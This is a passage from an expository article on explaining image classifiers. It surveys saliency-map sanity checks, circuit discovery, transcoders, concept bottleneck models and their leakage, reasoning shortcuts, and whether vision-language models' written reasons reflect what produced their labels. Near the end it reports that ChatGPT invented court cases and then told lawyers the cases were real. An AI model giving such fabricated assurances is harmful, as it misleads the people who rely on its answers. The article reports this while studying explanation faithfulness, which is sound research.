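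Both maps correctly give the top row more influence than the bottom row, but they don't show the more useful fact that the top row was enough for "chair" whatever the bottom row looked like.

A heatmap of a real photograph often looks right because it highlights the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the coefficients of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that explained them should have changed completely. Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same map however much of the network was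 random.

In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Much of that outline comes from the photograph, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixels' brightness. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

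In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

These tests catch only the worst failures. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, a map can pass both and still be uninformative. A stricter test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from each training picture and trains a new network on what is left. If those pixels were the important ones, the new network should do badly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several methods came close to random rankings on this test, and that changes to a picture that are too faint to see can alter its map. The maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), however, passed both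 the retraining test and the test with random coefficients.

Recent maps for vision transformers also contain real information. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment that masked a picture's 196 squares one at a time. For the best method, the classifier's performance on ImageNet averaged 0.55 over the whole process when the squares ranked least important were masked first, and 0.17 when the most important were masked first. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), adding pixels to a blank picture in the order given by a map raised the classifier's average confidence by 0.20 compared with a random order. But both experiments set the missing pixels to zero, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that filling gaps with a fixed value can distort the results. Using a larger network does not reliably improve the maps, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently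 Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

Even a perfect heatmap would show only where the influential pixels are. Suppose the map for a photograph of a chair highlights the seat. The network may have responded to a horizontal surface, to wood grain or to lighting common in furniture catalogues, and the map could look the same in all three cases. The map also has no intermediate steps, so it can't show whether the seat mattered on its own or only together with the legs.

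This is still enough to expose some shortcuts. If the map for a horse highlights a copyright tag in the corner, a person can see the problem. A map would help much less with traces of JPEG compression, which are spread over the whole photograph.

### Windows above, wheels below

To find intermediate steps, researchers have to study the units between the pixels and the score. The coefficient that links two units means little until researchers know what both units detect, so they have to start with the units, as Olah explains in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*.

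Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Zoom In* with InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found groups of linked detectors that seemed to carry out understandable procedures, and called them circuits. Later researchers usually define a circuit more strictly, as a subset of the network's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours.

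One unit in the second half of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its inputs include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. In a convolutional network, the connection between two detectors is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so a detector can respond to how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. The car detector responds to windows at the top of its patch of the picture and wheels at the bottom.

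As a simplified example, suppose the coefficients make a window add 1 to the car detector's total if it is in the top half of the patch and subtract 1 if it is in the bottom half, and make a wheel do the reverse. An upright car then gets 1 + 1 = 2, while an upside-down car gets −2, which the unit turns into zero.

Circuits found in InceptionV1 are about as close as anyone has come to finding a readable derivation inside a vision network. One of them resembles a proof by cases. Some units detect dog heads facing left, others detect dog heads facing right, and the two groups suppress each other. Later units respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have detected dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

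The name given to such a detector is a hypothesis about what activates it. Olah and colleagues tested this most thoroughly for a family of units that seemed to detect curves. The pictures they generated to activate these units as strongly as possible contained curves. When they drew artificial curves, each unit responded only near one orientation. When they rotated a picture, one unit gradually stopped responding as the unit for the next orientation started. They concluded that curves do activate these units, but could not rule out that something else occasionally does too.

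In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve detectors by hand. The trained network combines lines and short curves into longer curves, and each detector checks for a suitable tangent at every point along its curve. The team set the coefficients of an artificial version on this principle, without any training. It responded to curves of various sizes and orientations much as the original did, but handled colours and textures less well. The circuit has around 50,000 coefficients, but the explanation is short because many of the units are rotated copies of one another.

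The rest of InceptionV1 is harder to interpret. Even the curve detectors have many small coefficients whose purpose is unclear. One unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single coefficient between them stands for 25 possible connections. The layer after the car detector also mixes meanings, spreading the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, which is an example of superposition.

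### Removing connections until the label changes

Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual units. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) automate the search for circuits in vision transformers. They represent the network as a graph of nodes joined by arrows and look for a small set of arrows that can produce the right label.

Each node is a large component of the network, either an attention head or the small network of units that follows the attention stage in each layer. Each layer has several heads, which mix information between the picture's squares in different ways. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as their input. An arrow from one component to another therefore stands for one term in the sum that the second component receives, and researchers can change that term for one receiver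 without changing it for the others.

To keep the search manageable, all the heads in a layer share one input node. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph has roughly 2,000 arrows. To find a circuit for zebras, the researchers do the following:

1. They collect 128 photographs of zebras that the network labels correctly.
2. They pair each photograph with a copy in which software has cut out the zebra and painted a plausible background over the gap.
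3. They run the network on the originals and the copies and record what each component adds to the running total.
4. They go through the arrows. For each one, they replace the contribution from the original with the contribution from the copy. If the zebra score hardly changes, the replacement stays and the arrow is out of the circuit. Otherwise they restore the arrow.

At the end, only the remaining arrows carry information about the zebra. The rest of the network still runs, but on values computed from pictures without a zebra.

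On ViT-Base, circuits with fewer than 10% of the arrows, or at most about 200, kept near-perfect accuracy on their class. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many arrows for similar accuracy. Small circuits also occur outside transformers. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, a median of 5% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace it.

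Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to correct a fault in OpenCLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. Writing a word such as "orange" across a photograph often makes OpenCLIP return that word as the label. The researchers found circuits for this error and suppressed the text's effect along the circuits' arrows. With large text, the error rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to randomly chosen arrows was much less effective, which is good evidence that the circuits help cause the error.

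The accuracy figures for the class circuits are less informative than they look, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A zebra circuit that answered "zebra" for every picture would score 100%. The researchers partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell the two apart.

A bigger limitation is that the painted-out copies keep the original background. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design so that the circuits would reflect the object. But if a classifier recognised wolves purely by the snow behind them, the search could remove every arrow without changing the label, because the snow is in both versions of each photograph. The resulting empty circuit might at least alert the user. If the classifier relied on both the wolf and the snow, the circuit would show only the part that depends on the wolf.

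### Many circuits for one class

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, they got different circuits. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of arrows two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits with 100 arrows each that share 75 have a similarity of 75/125, or 0.6.

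Some arrows were stable across repeated searches, with 34.5% appearing in at least 90% of the 20 runs per class. Related classes had more arrows in common. For example, the circuit for one breed of corgi was much more like the circuit for the other than the circuit for a revolver. The least stable arrows were mostly those leaving attention heads.

Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects redundancy in the network. Suppose routes A and B each add 1 to the zebra score, and any score above 0.5 produces the label. If the search tries removing A first, it discards A because B is enough, and then has to keep B. If it tries removing B first, it keeps A instead. Each resulting circuit is sufficient for the label, but the full network uses both routes. Someone who saw only the circuit with B would wrongly expect blocking B in the full network to change the label.

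The integral of x cos x also had two derivations, and either one proved the answer. A circuit is useful because it describes what produced the label "zebra", not because it proves that the photograph shows one, so leaving out half of the causes is a more serious fault than leaving out one of the derivations.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from using too few photographs rather than from redundancy, because the overlap rose steadily as the researchers increased the number from 8 to 128. They suggest treating the search's result as a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. That seems sensible, but a distribution is much harder to read than one circuit.

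In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the stable parts. They delete each photograph from the collection with a probability of 0.6, run an existing search on the remainder, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part goes into the final circuit only if the searches select it with a probability above 0.95. Anani and colleagues prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit would then survive a certain number of changes to the collection. That number is log(1.5 − 0.95)/log 0.6, or 1.17, rounded down to 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. Larger collections can support much stronger guarantees.

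The circuits also look more sensible. For digital watches, the method kept units that respond to watch faces and dials, and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. In ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, the certified circuits correctly labelled 95% of the ImageNet pictures of their classes, compared with 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a much harder collection, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%.

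Anani and colleagues take these results as evidence that the circuits capture the intended concept. But they too tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit could score well by returning that class too readily. A circuit that gets 94% right where the network gets 7% right is also a poor description of the network. If a wrist makes the network more likely to answer "watch", then removing the wrist detectors may make the circuit a better classifier but a less faithful explanation.

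### Tracing one picture through a substitute

A circuit for a whole class explains every zebra photograph the same way, so it can't provide a reason specific to one of them. Its nodes are also too large to name. In ViT-Base, the small network in a single layer is one node and has about 4.7 million coefficients. Some researchers therefore break the nodes into smaller features and trace how these affect one another for a single photograph.

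One tool for finding these steps is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a combination of a few features from a long list. Since only a few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a single meaning. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some units with several meanings into simpler features.

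A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate a component instead of describing its output. It takes the same input as one of a transformer's small networks of units and predicts that network's output using sparse features. Researchers can replace all these small networks with transcoders to get a replacement model that behaves approximately like the original and has parts that may be easier to name.

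Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built a replacement for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model that takes pictures and text and produces text. For a particular picture and prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which is a kind of trace written in terms of features. Its nodes include the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. They calculate this contribution by multiplying the first node's activity by the rate at which the second responds to it. In the four-pixel network, the arrow from h₁ to the score would have the value 1 × 2 = 2, and the one from h₂ would have the value 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

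People name each feature by looking at the pictures and passages that activate it most strongly and deciding what these have in common. They also group features that seem to do the same job. For a picture of a sea otter, Yang and colleagues needed 30 more otter pictures to become confident about some features. A graph usually has fewer than 2,000 features after pruning, and collecting the examples for about 1,000 of them takes 20 hours on a high-end processor. The researchers regard human labelling as the most accurate method available, but say the effort makes it difficult to evaluate the circuits quantitatively.

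The graphs can suggest explanations for mistakes. Vision-language models sometimes miscount the fingers on a six-fingered hand. In Gemma, features for hands strongly activated features for "five", while visual features for "six" stayed weak. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars, suppressed the features for Mars and switched on features from a picture of Earth, which changed the output to Earth.

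These experiments show what causes the replacement model's output, but they are only indirect evidence about Gemma itself. The transcoders also cover only the part of Gemma that produces text, not the image encoder that first processes the picture. For the encoder, Yang and colleagues use heatmaps of its attention, which sometimes miss the relevant regions. These heatmaps are the only explanation of how the model gets from pixels to the first nameable features, and those are the steps that matter most for an image classifier.

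In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply transcoders directly to the image encoders of CLIP and DINO, two families of vision models, to study how these encoders connect icons with abstract words. In one example, features for colours and simple shapes lead to features for fire and a face, which lead to "angry". Changing the intermediate features affected recognition of the abstract concept, so these features seem to be genuine steps.

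The features' names are less certain. A language model, GPT-5-nano, lists what is visible in each icon, and the method labels a feature with words that tend to appear when it is active. It then discards words for anything not in the icon. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled "red" in an icon with no circles. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the feature's other meaning. Ding and colleagues had the lists checked by people, who found that an average of 0.68 words out of ten described nothing visible. This is good evidence about what the icons contain, but it does not test whether the features have the right names. The tracing also follows only positive contributions, so the graph omits evidence against "angry".

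### Is an influence a reason?

A well-tested circuit shows which parts of a network cause its output. If suppressing a detector changes the label, then the detector affected the label, regardless of what people call the detector. To turn the circuit into an argument about a photograph, people also have to name the detectors and interpret the links between them.

The name people give a detector could be wrong. A dinner plate might activate a "wheel detector", so an active wheel detector does not prove that the photograph contains a wheel. The work on curve detectors shows that people can gather strong evidence for a name, but they have done this for few detectors, and interpreting a circuit requires such evidence for every node.

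The links are harder to read as rules. Suppose the simplified car detector has a bias of −1.5, and windows above and wheels below each contribute 1. Either alone leaves a negative total, so the unit outputs zero. Together they give 0.5, so the unit seems to follow the rule "windows above and wheels below, so car". But detectors can respond more or less strongly. If the wheel detector's output is 3 and there are no windows, the total is 1.5, three times as high as for the ordinary car. The unit only adds its inputs, and the coefficients don't show whether strong evidence of wheels should make up for missing windows.

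A defender of circuits could answer that "wheels below, windows above, so car" is already a reason. Most people would give a similar one if asked why a photograph shows a car, and they couldn't state a rule without exceptions either. MYCIN's rules handled uncertain evidence, and Stark and Bowyer's rules accepted a trash can, so it would be unfair to reject the car detector because its rule also accepts a bus.

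This answer is largely right. The reason is specific to the photograph, and anyone can check it by looking for the wheels and windows, which would usually be missing from a picture of a chair. Researchers can also test whether the network depended on these features by painting out the wheels and measuring the car detector's response. The rule is approximate because the network sums evidence, but it can still describe what the network does with ordinary photographs.

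But the reason supports the car detector's output, not the network's final label. The detector's signal passes into units that mainly respond to dogs, and *Zoom In* doesn't trace it from there to a label. ImageNet has no label "car", only narrower ones such as "convertible", and wheels and windows don't distinguish a convertible from a minivan.

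## Building the steps into the classifier

The builder of a classifier can choose its readable steps before training starts. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, a network g scores the picture x on a list of named concepts, c = g(x). A second function f computes the label from those scores alone, y = f(c). The network g is as hard to read as any other, but f can be simple enough to read, such as a short weighted sum.

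Suppose a classifier has to tell chairs from stools using three concepts, each with a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Its last step might be

score = 3 × seat + 2 × back + 1 × legs − 4.5

with the label "chair" if the score is positive and "stool" otherwise. The formula resembles the last line of the four-pixel network, but its inputs have names. The training procedure penalises g whenever its score for "back" disagrees with what a person recorded about the picture.

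Suppose a coat covers the back of a chair, and g returns 0.9 for seat, 0.1 for back and 0.8 for legs. The score is 2.7 + 0.2 + 0.8 − 4.5 = −0.8, so the label is "stool". A person who reads the three concept scores can see which one is wrong, set "back" to 1 and rerun the last step. The score rises to 1.0 and the label changes to "chair". Researchers call this an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that interventions also let experts add what they know. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to convey by editing pixels.

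The design requires someone to label every training picture for every concept, so much of the research uses one collection of bird photographs, CUB. According to *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), CUB has 11,788 pictures of 200 species, and each picture is marked for the presence or absence of 312 attributes, such as "black leg".

### Stored parts, trees and hierarchies

A step doesn't have to be a named property. In ProtoPNet, the bird classifier among Rudin's examples, the reason for a label has the form "this looks like that". For each patch of the photograph, it measures the distance d between the network's numbers for the patch and its numbers for a stored part of a training photograph. *Beyond L₂* (2026) gives the formula that turns this distance into a similarity:

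similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

If the small constant ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a distance of 3 scores 0.1. The classifier keeps each stored part's best score over all the patches and uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose the label. A similar classifier for furniture might label a picture "rocking chair" because one patch closely matches a curved runner in a training photograph.

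A reader can compare the two patches, but the network compares lists of numbers that represent them, so the patches could match in colour, in shape or in some way nobody would notice. Changing an irrelevant part of a picture can also change which stored parts match best. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) reports that small changes to pictures reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. Its method leaves the underlying network fixed and matches each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed list of parts. One version lost only 1.7 percentage points on the same test. Another version, limited to ten parts per species, identified 86.1% of birds correctly, and ten comparisons are few enough for a person to read.

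In a decision tree, each step is a question whose answer determines the next question. The path for a kitchen chair might be "Is there a seat? Yes. Is there a back? Yes. Are there curved runners? No." *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning and found that trees and rule sets were the most common kind of explanation.

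Some researchers fit a decision tree to a trained network's answers. Such a tree may match the network's labels on nearly every picture and still misdescribe how the network reached them. Others use a network to answer each question in the tree, so that the path through the tree produces the label. This path is faithful, but mistakes accumulate along it. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a path of five questions is entirely right 77% of the time, and a path of 14 only 49%. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods vary widely between studies, which makes it hard to give a typical accuracy for trees.

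Fourteen is the number of levels in the hierarchy of categories behind ImageNet's labels. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use this hierarchy with CLIP, which represents each picture as a list of 768 numbers. They average the lists for a class's training pictures to get a list for the class, and average again to get lists for broader categories. Each step down the hierarchy is then the difference between two lists. In a shortened hierarchy, the path to "rocking chair" would be

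furniture + (chair − furniture) + (rocking chair − chair)

which adds up to the list for "rocking chair" because the other terms cancel. For a new picture, the method looks for a path whose steps, with adjustable weights, add up to approximately the picture's own list. It keeps several partial paths at once and drops those that fit worst, so an early mistake need not ruin the result. A weighted sum of the steps then gives the label.

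On two small sets of pictures, this method was about as accurate as the alternatives Nguyen and colleagues tested, including one that simply compares each picture with the class averages. On ImageNet, it did better than the other readable methods when each class had few training pictures. The path is easy to read, but "it is a rocking chair because it is a chair" leaves out what distinguishes a rocking chair from other chairs. That information is in the last difference, a list of 768 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference between "polar bear" and "bear" represents something like white fur, but this is an interpretation of the numbers.

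### Programs that call detectors

A program can assemble a longer chain. In two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model wrote a short Python program for each question about a picture. The program called learned tools, such as an object detector, and combined their results with ordinary code. To tell a chair from a stool, such a program might do the following:

1. Call the detector to find a seat, and stop if there is none.
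2. Call the detector again to find a back.
3. Compare the positions of the two regions, and check that the back is above the seat.
4. Return "chair" if it is, and "stool" otherwise.

This is a real derivation, because every line has a stated meaning, anyone can check the comparison of positions, and running the program produces the label. It works much like Stark and Bowyer's chair recogniser, except that its premises come from a network instead of a CAD file. If the detector mistakes a shelf for a seat, the later steps are still valid but the label may be wrong. AlphaIntegrator was safer because its network only proposed steps and a symbolic engine made sure they were correct, whereas nothing here checks the network's output.

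VisProg needed a new module for every new type of question, as *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) points out. Its successors are more flexible. PyVision (2025) can build new tools while working on a question. The system in *VisualCoding* (2026) writes one program for a whole family of tasks, revises it by running it on labelled examples, and then freezes it for reuse. The frozen program is much closer to a classifier, and users can inspect it once and know what steps it will apply to the next picture.

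In VisualCoding, a valid output from the program is the answer, if the program covers the question. Some other recent systems return the tools' results to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), for instance, converts the results into structured cues for the model. Each cue may be readable and correct, but the model produces the answer inside a network, so a reader can't tell whether it used the cues. *CodeV* (2025) argues that researchers need to test whether such systems use their tools faithfully, and to train the systems to do so.

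### Hidden information in the scores

Building readable steps into a classifier often lowers its accuracy only slightly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared concept bottleneck models with unrestricted networks, and Janusz and colleagues made the same comparison for classifiers that use stored parts. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different networks.

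| Kind of step | Pictures | With steps | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts (Almudévar and colleagues) | Birds | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| Named concepts (Almudévar and colleagues) | Animals | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| Stored parts (Janusz and colleagues) | Birds | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| Stored parts (Janusz and colleagues) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Stored parts (Janusz and colleagues) | ImageNet, a larger network | 82.9% | 84.1% |

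Results for the original ProtoPNet are more mixed. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) reports that ProtoPNet was 0.7 and 2.3 points more accurate than two unrestricted networks, and 3.5 points less accurate than a third.

The bird result for named concepts is suspiciously good. Almudévar and colleagues used attributes from only 12 of the collection's 27 groups, and the missing attributes also help to distinguish species, so a label that depended only on those 12 groups should have been less accurate.

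The explanation is leakage, which means that concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the concepts are still seat, back and legs, but the labels are now "rocking chair" and "folding chair". Both kinds of chair have all three parts, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But g could return 0.98 for the seat of every rocking chair and 0.93 for the seat of every folding chair. Both scores correctly indicate a seat, and f can get every label right by checking whether the score is above 0.95. Training g and f together favours this arrangement because it reduces errors in the predicted labels. Someone who reads a seat score of 0.98 can't tell that it also indicates curved runners.

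*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible classifier that uses only the true concepts. If the two kinds of chair are equally common, the leakage is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. Leakage may also show up in a plot of the scores, since *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that it adds structure to their distribution. Here, the seat scores would form two separate clusters near 1 instead of a single cluster.

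In an extreme case, Almudévar and colleagues trained models to identify an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which are nearly useless for the purpose. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9% when they stopped the concept scores from carrying extra information.

Leakage also makes interventions risky. In the chair example, if a person correctly set "seat" to 1 for a folding chair, the label would change to "rocking chair". Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary model's errors.

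Their repair pulls each concept's internal score toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise. The noise then hides small differences between two pictures that both contain a seat. At the strongest setting, accuracy at classifying birds fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, while accuracy on the concepts fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. A simpler repair rounds every concept to "present" or "absent" before computing the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can affect one another and the label.

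Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is often the wrong goal, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird pictures, a model with very little leakage was 47.6% accurate. A second model had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts, and its training rewarded correct labels when it received the true concepts. This model was 73.3% accurate, predicted the concepts about as well, and responded better to interventions. For a typical species, about four of the five largest coefficients were the same in both models.

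This is good evidence that the second model uses the named concepts, but 500 small coefficients can together outweigh five large ones. Its explanation for a label consists of named concepts, such as a red eye and black wings, plus numbers with no stated meaning. That may be the best option for a practical classifier. It is better than a hidden signal because a reader can calculate how much the unnamed numbers contributed to the score.

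### A blue jay with a yellow crown

A concept score can also be wrong about the picture in ways that ordinary tests miss. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one feature changed from what is normal for its species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They then checked whether models trained on real birds detected the change.

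On ordinary test photographs, a standard concept bottleneck model got 96.9% of the concepts right. On the altered birds, it detected the new feature in only 34.3% of pictures and wrongly reported the old one in 46.0%. People identified the new feature 94.0% of the time. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer the concepts from the species. If so, the explanation "it is a blue jay because it has a blue crown" reverses the order of the model's inference.

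The usual training labels make this easy. Annotations of individual photographs are inconsistent, so researchers often give every picture of a species the same list of attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network that recognises the species can then get every concept right in training without using the crown. For 17 attributes that Bader and colleagues examined, only 57.5% of the labels on individual photographs agreed with the species list.

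Bader and colleagues tested several possible fixes, but none worked well. Training on the labels for individual photographs reduced detection of the new feature to 27.1%. Using a separate network for each concept reduced it to 0.4%, apparently because these networks almost never predicted that the tested features were present. The best model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, reached 45.7%.

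Bader and colleagues point out that this is below the 50% expected from coin flips. The comparison is a little harsh, since coin flips would also give the old feature in half of the pictures, and this model gave it in only 12.8%. Large models trained on captioned pictures also did better than chance. EVA-CLIP, for example, picked the new feature from a list in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 9.3% for guessing.

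One likely cause is that the training pictures contain too few combinations of features. Adding pictures like the altered blue jay could supply more combinations, much as the non-arches did in Winston's lessons, although Bader and colleagues made their pictures for testing. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) offers artificial data sets in which a known rule connects the concepts to the label. Researchers can use them to change one factor at a time and trace a failure to its cause, but good results on these simplified tasks may not carry over to real photographs.

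### Right labels from swapped concepts

Because labelling concepts is expensive, some builders write f as a logical rule and train g using only the final labels. Suppose the rule is that an object is a chair if and only if it has a seat and a back. The network might learn to output "seat" when it detects a back and "back" when it detects a seat. The rule requires both, so every final label would still be correct, and more pictures labelled "chair" or "not a chair" would never reveal the swap. But the explanation for why a stool is not a chair would be that it has a back and no seat.

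In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut. Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still makes the car stop whenever it should. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

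More examples sometimes help. Suppose a network has to learn to read digits from a single training example, a handwritten 4 and 5 labeled with their sum, 9. It could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. Adding a pair of 4s labeled 8 rules this out. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping "seat" and "back" leaves the chair rule unchanged, so the labels don't show whether the network has confused the two. Ruling out every swap of two concepts is not enough, because rotating three or more in a cycle may still leave the rules unchanged.

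The most direct repair is to label the concepts. Another is to add a task in which swapped concepts give wrong labels, such as recognising stools, which have a seat but no back. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties the concepts to prototypes. Other methods try to reveal the ambiguity instead of removing it, for example by training several networks and treating a concept as doubtful when they disagree about it. Marconato and colleagues consider an effective repair that doesn't need a lot of extra labelling to be an open problem.

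### Where the explanation stops

All these designs leave some question to a network, such as whether the picture contains a seat. A builder could add another step that derives "seat" from "flat surface", "roughly level" and "at knee height". A network would then have to detect flat surfaces, perhaps from edges and shading, which it would have to extract from pixels.

An edge is easy to define in terms of pixels, as a place where brightness changes sharply. Getting from edges to surfaces and seats is harder, because most of the features the network combines along the way have no name. The general problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for is called symbol grounding.

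Mathematical derivations stop somewhere too. The argument about the integral relies on rules of calculus, which rest on axioms that nobody derives, so stopping is not a fault in itself. But axioms are general and stay the same from one problem to the next, so mathematicians can examine them once. The classifier's derivation stops at claims such as "There is a seat in this picture", which is a new claim about each photograph and may be false. Such a claim is more like the formula that a user types into an algebra system, except that a network supplies it.

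This matters less if readers can check the claim. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a seat, however the network detected it. But a person who can see the seat can usually see the chair too, so the derivation adds little. The derivation is more useful when the concepts are easier to recognise than the label. For example, most people can see that a bird has a red eye, but far fewer can identify it as a western grebe.

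A reader who looks at the picture would also notice the mistake about the blue jay, because its crown is visibly yellow, but would miss the leakage in the rocking chair example. The chair does have a seat, and the photograph doesn't show that f uses the difference between 0.98 and 0.93.

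## Reasons given in words, by models and by people

Someone who wants to know why a picture got the label "chair" can also ask in English. A vision-language model can give both a label and reasons for it in response to one prompt. It might answer, "The object has a flat seat at knee height, four legs and an upright back. A stool would have no back, so this is a chair." A reader can compare each statement with the photograph and read the whole reply in a few seconds, whereas an attribution graph takes hours of labelling before anyone can read it. But the graph records influences inside a network, and these sentences may have little to do with what produced the label.

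### One process for the label and the reasons

Most vision-language models begin much as a vision transformer does, by turning patches of the picture into lists of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into visual tokens, which the text-producing part of the model can process alongside words (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026, *Look Where You Say You're Looking*). This part writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. For each new token, attention draws information from the picture, the prompt and the text written so far. The network then scores every token it could write next, and it uses this same process to produce "chair", "seat" or "upright".

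The reasons can affect the label only if the model writes them first. They are then a chain of thought and become part of the input for the label. But the visual tokens are still available, so the label can also depend directly on the picture. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of this with two routes to the answer, one through the written steps and one around them.

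Suppose a model has to choose between "chair" and "stool", and it returns "chair" if this score is positive:

score = 2 × table + text

Here "table" is 1 if a dining table is in view and 0 if not, while "text" is 1 if the written reasons mention a back and −1 if they deny one. When a table is in view and the reasons mention a back, the score is 3. If someone edits the reasons to deny the back, the score falls to 1, but the label is still "chair" because the table alone is enough to produce it.

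Editing the text would expose this case, but it would miss another. Suppose the score depends only on the text, and the model writes "it has a back" whenever a table is in view, because the chairs in its training pictures usually stood at tables. The table then determines the label through a sentence that never mentions it. Editing that sentence changes the label, which makes the back look like the real reason. Someone would have to change the picture to discover the table's role.

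Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model generates a requested explanation word by word, like any other output, and that the result only resembles a justification. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the reply that the cases were real.

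Sarkar also argues that the explanation can't reflect the process behind the answer if the model has no access to information about that process. Transformers do have some access, because when they write a later word, attention can use numbers that the network computed while processing earlier words. But ordinary training rewards text that fits the request and does not compare explanations with those numbers, so there is no particular reason to expect an accurate report.

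### Stricter formats

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested whether vision-language models could give reasons in forms closer to a derivation. In each trial, a model received one or five labelled pictures for each of two to four classes, and then had to label a new picture. The pictures came from four collections, covering everyday objects, textures, flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. The researchers ran the same trials in five formats:

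- The model gives only the label.
- It gives a short explanation in ordinary English.
- It lists the visible features that support the label.
- It lists features, writes an IF–THEN rule for each class, and names the rule that fits the picture.
- It writes axioms in description logic, a formal language for definitions that computers can reason with.

In the last format, a model might define a chair as anything with the features "seat" and "back", record that the new picture has both, and name the definition that applies. The prompts put the explanation before the label, so the explanation could affect the label.

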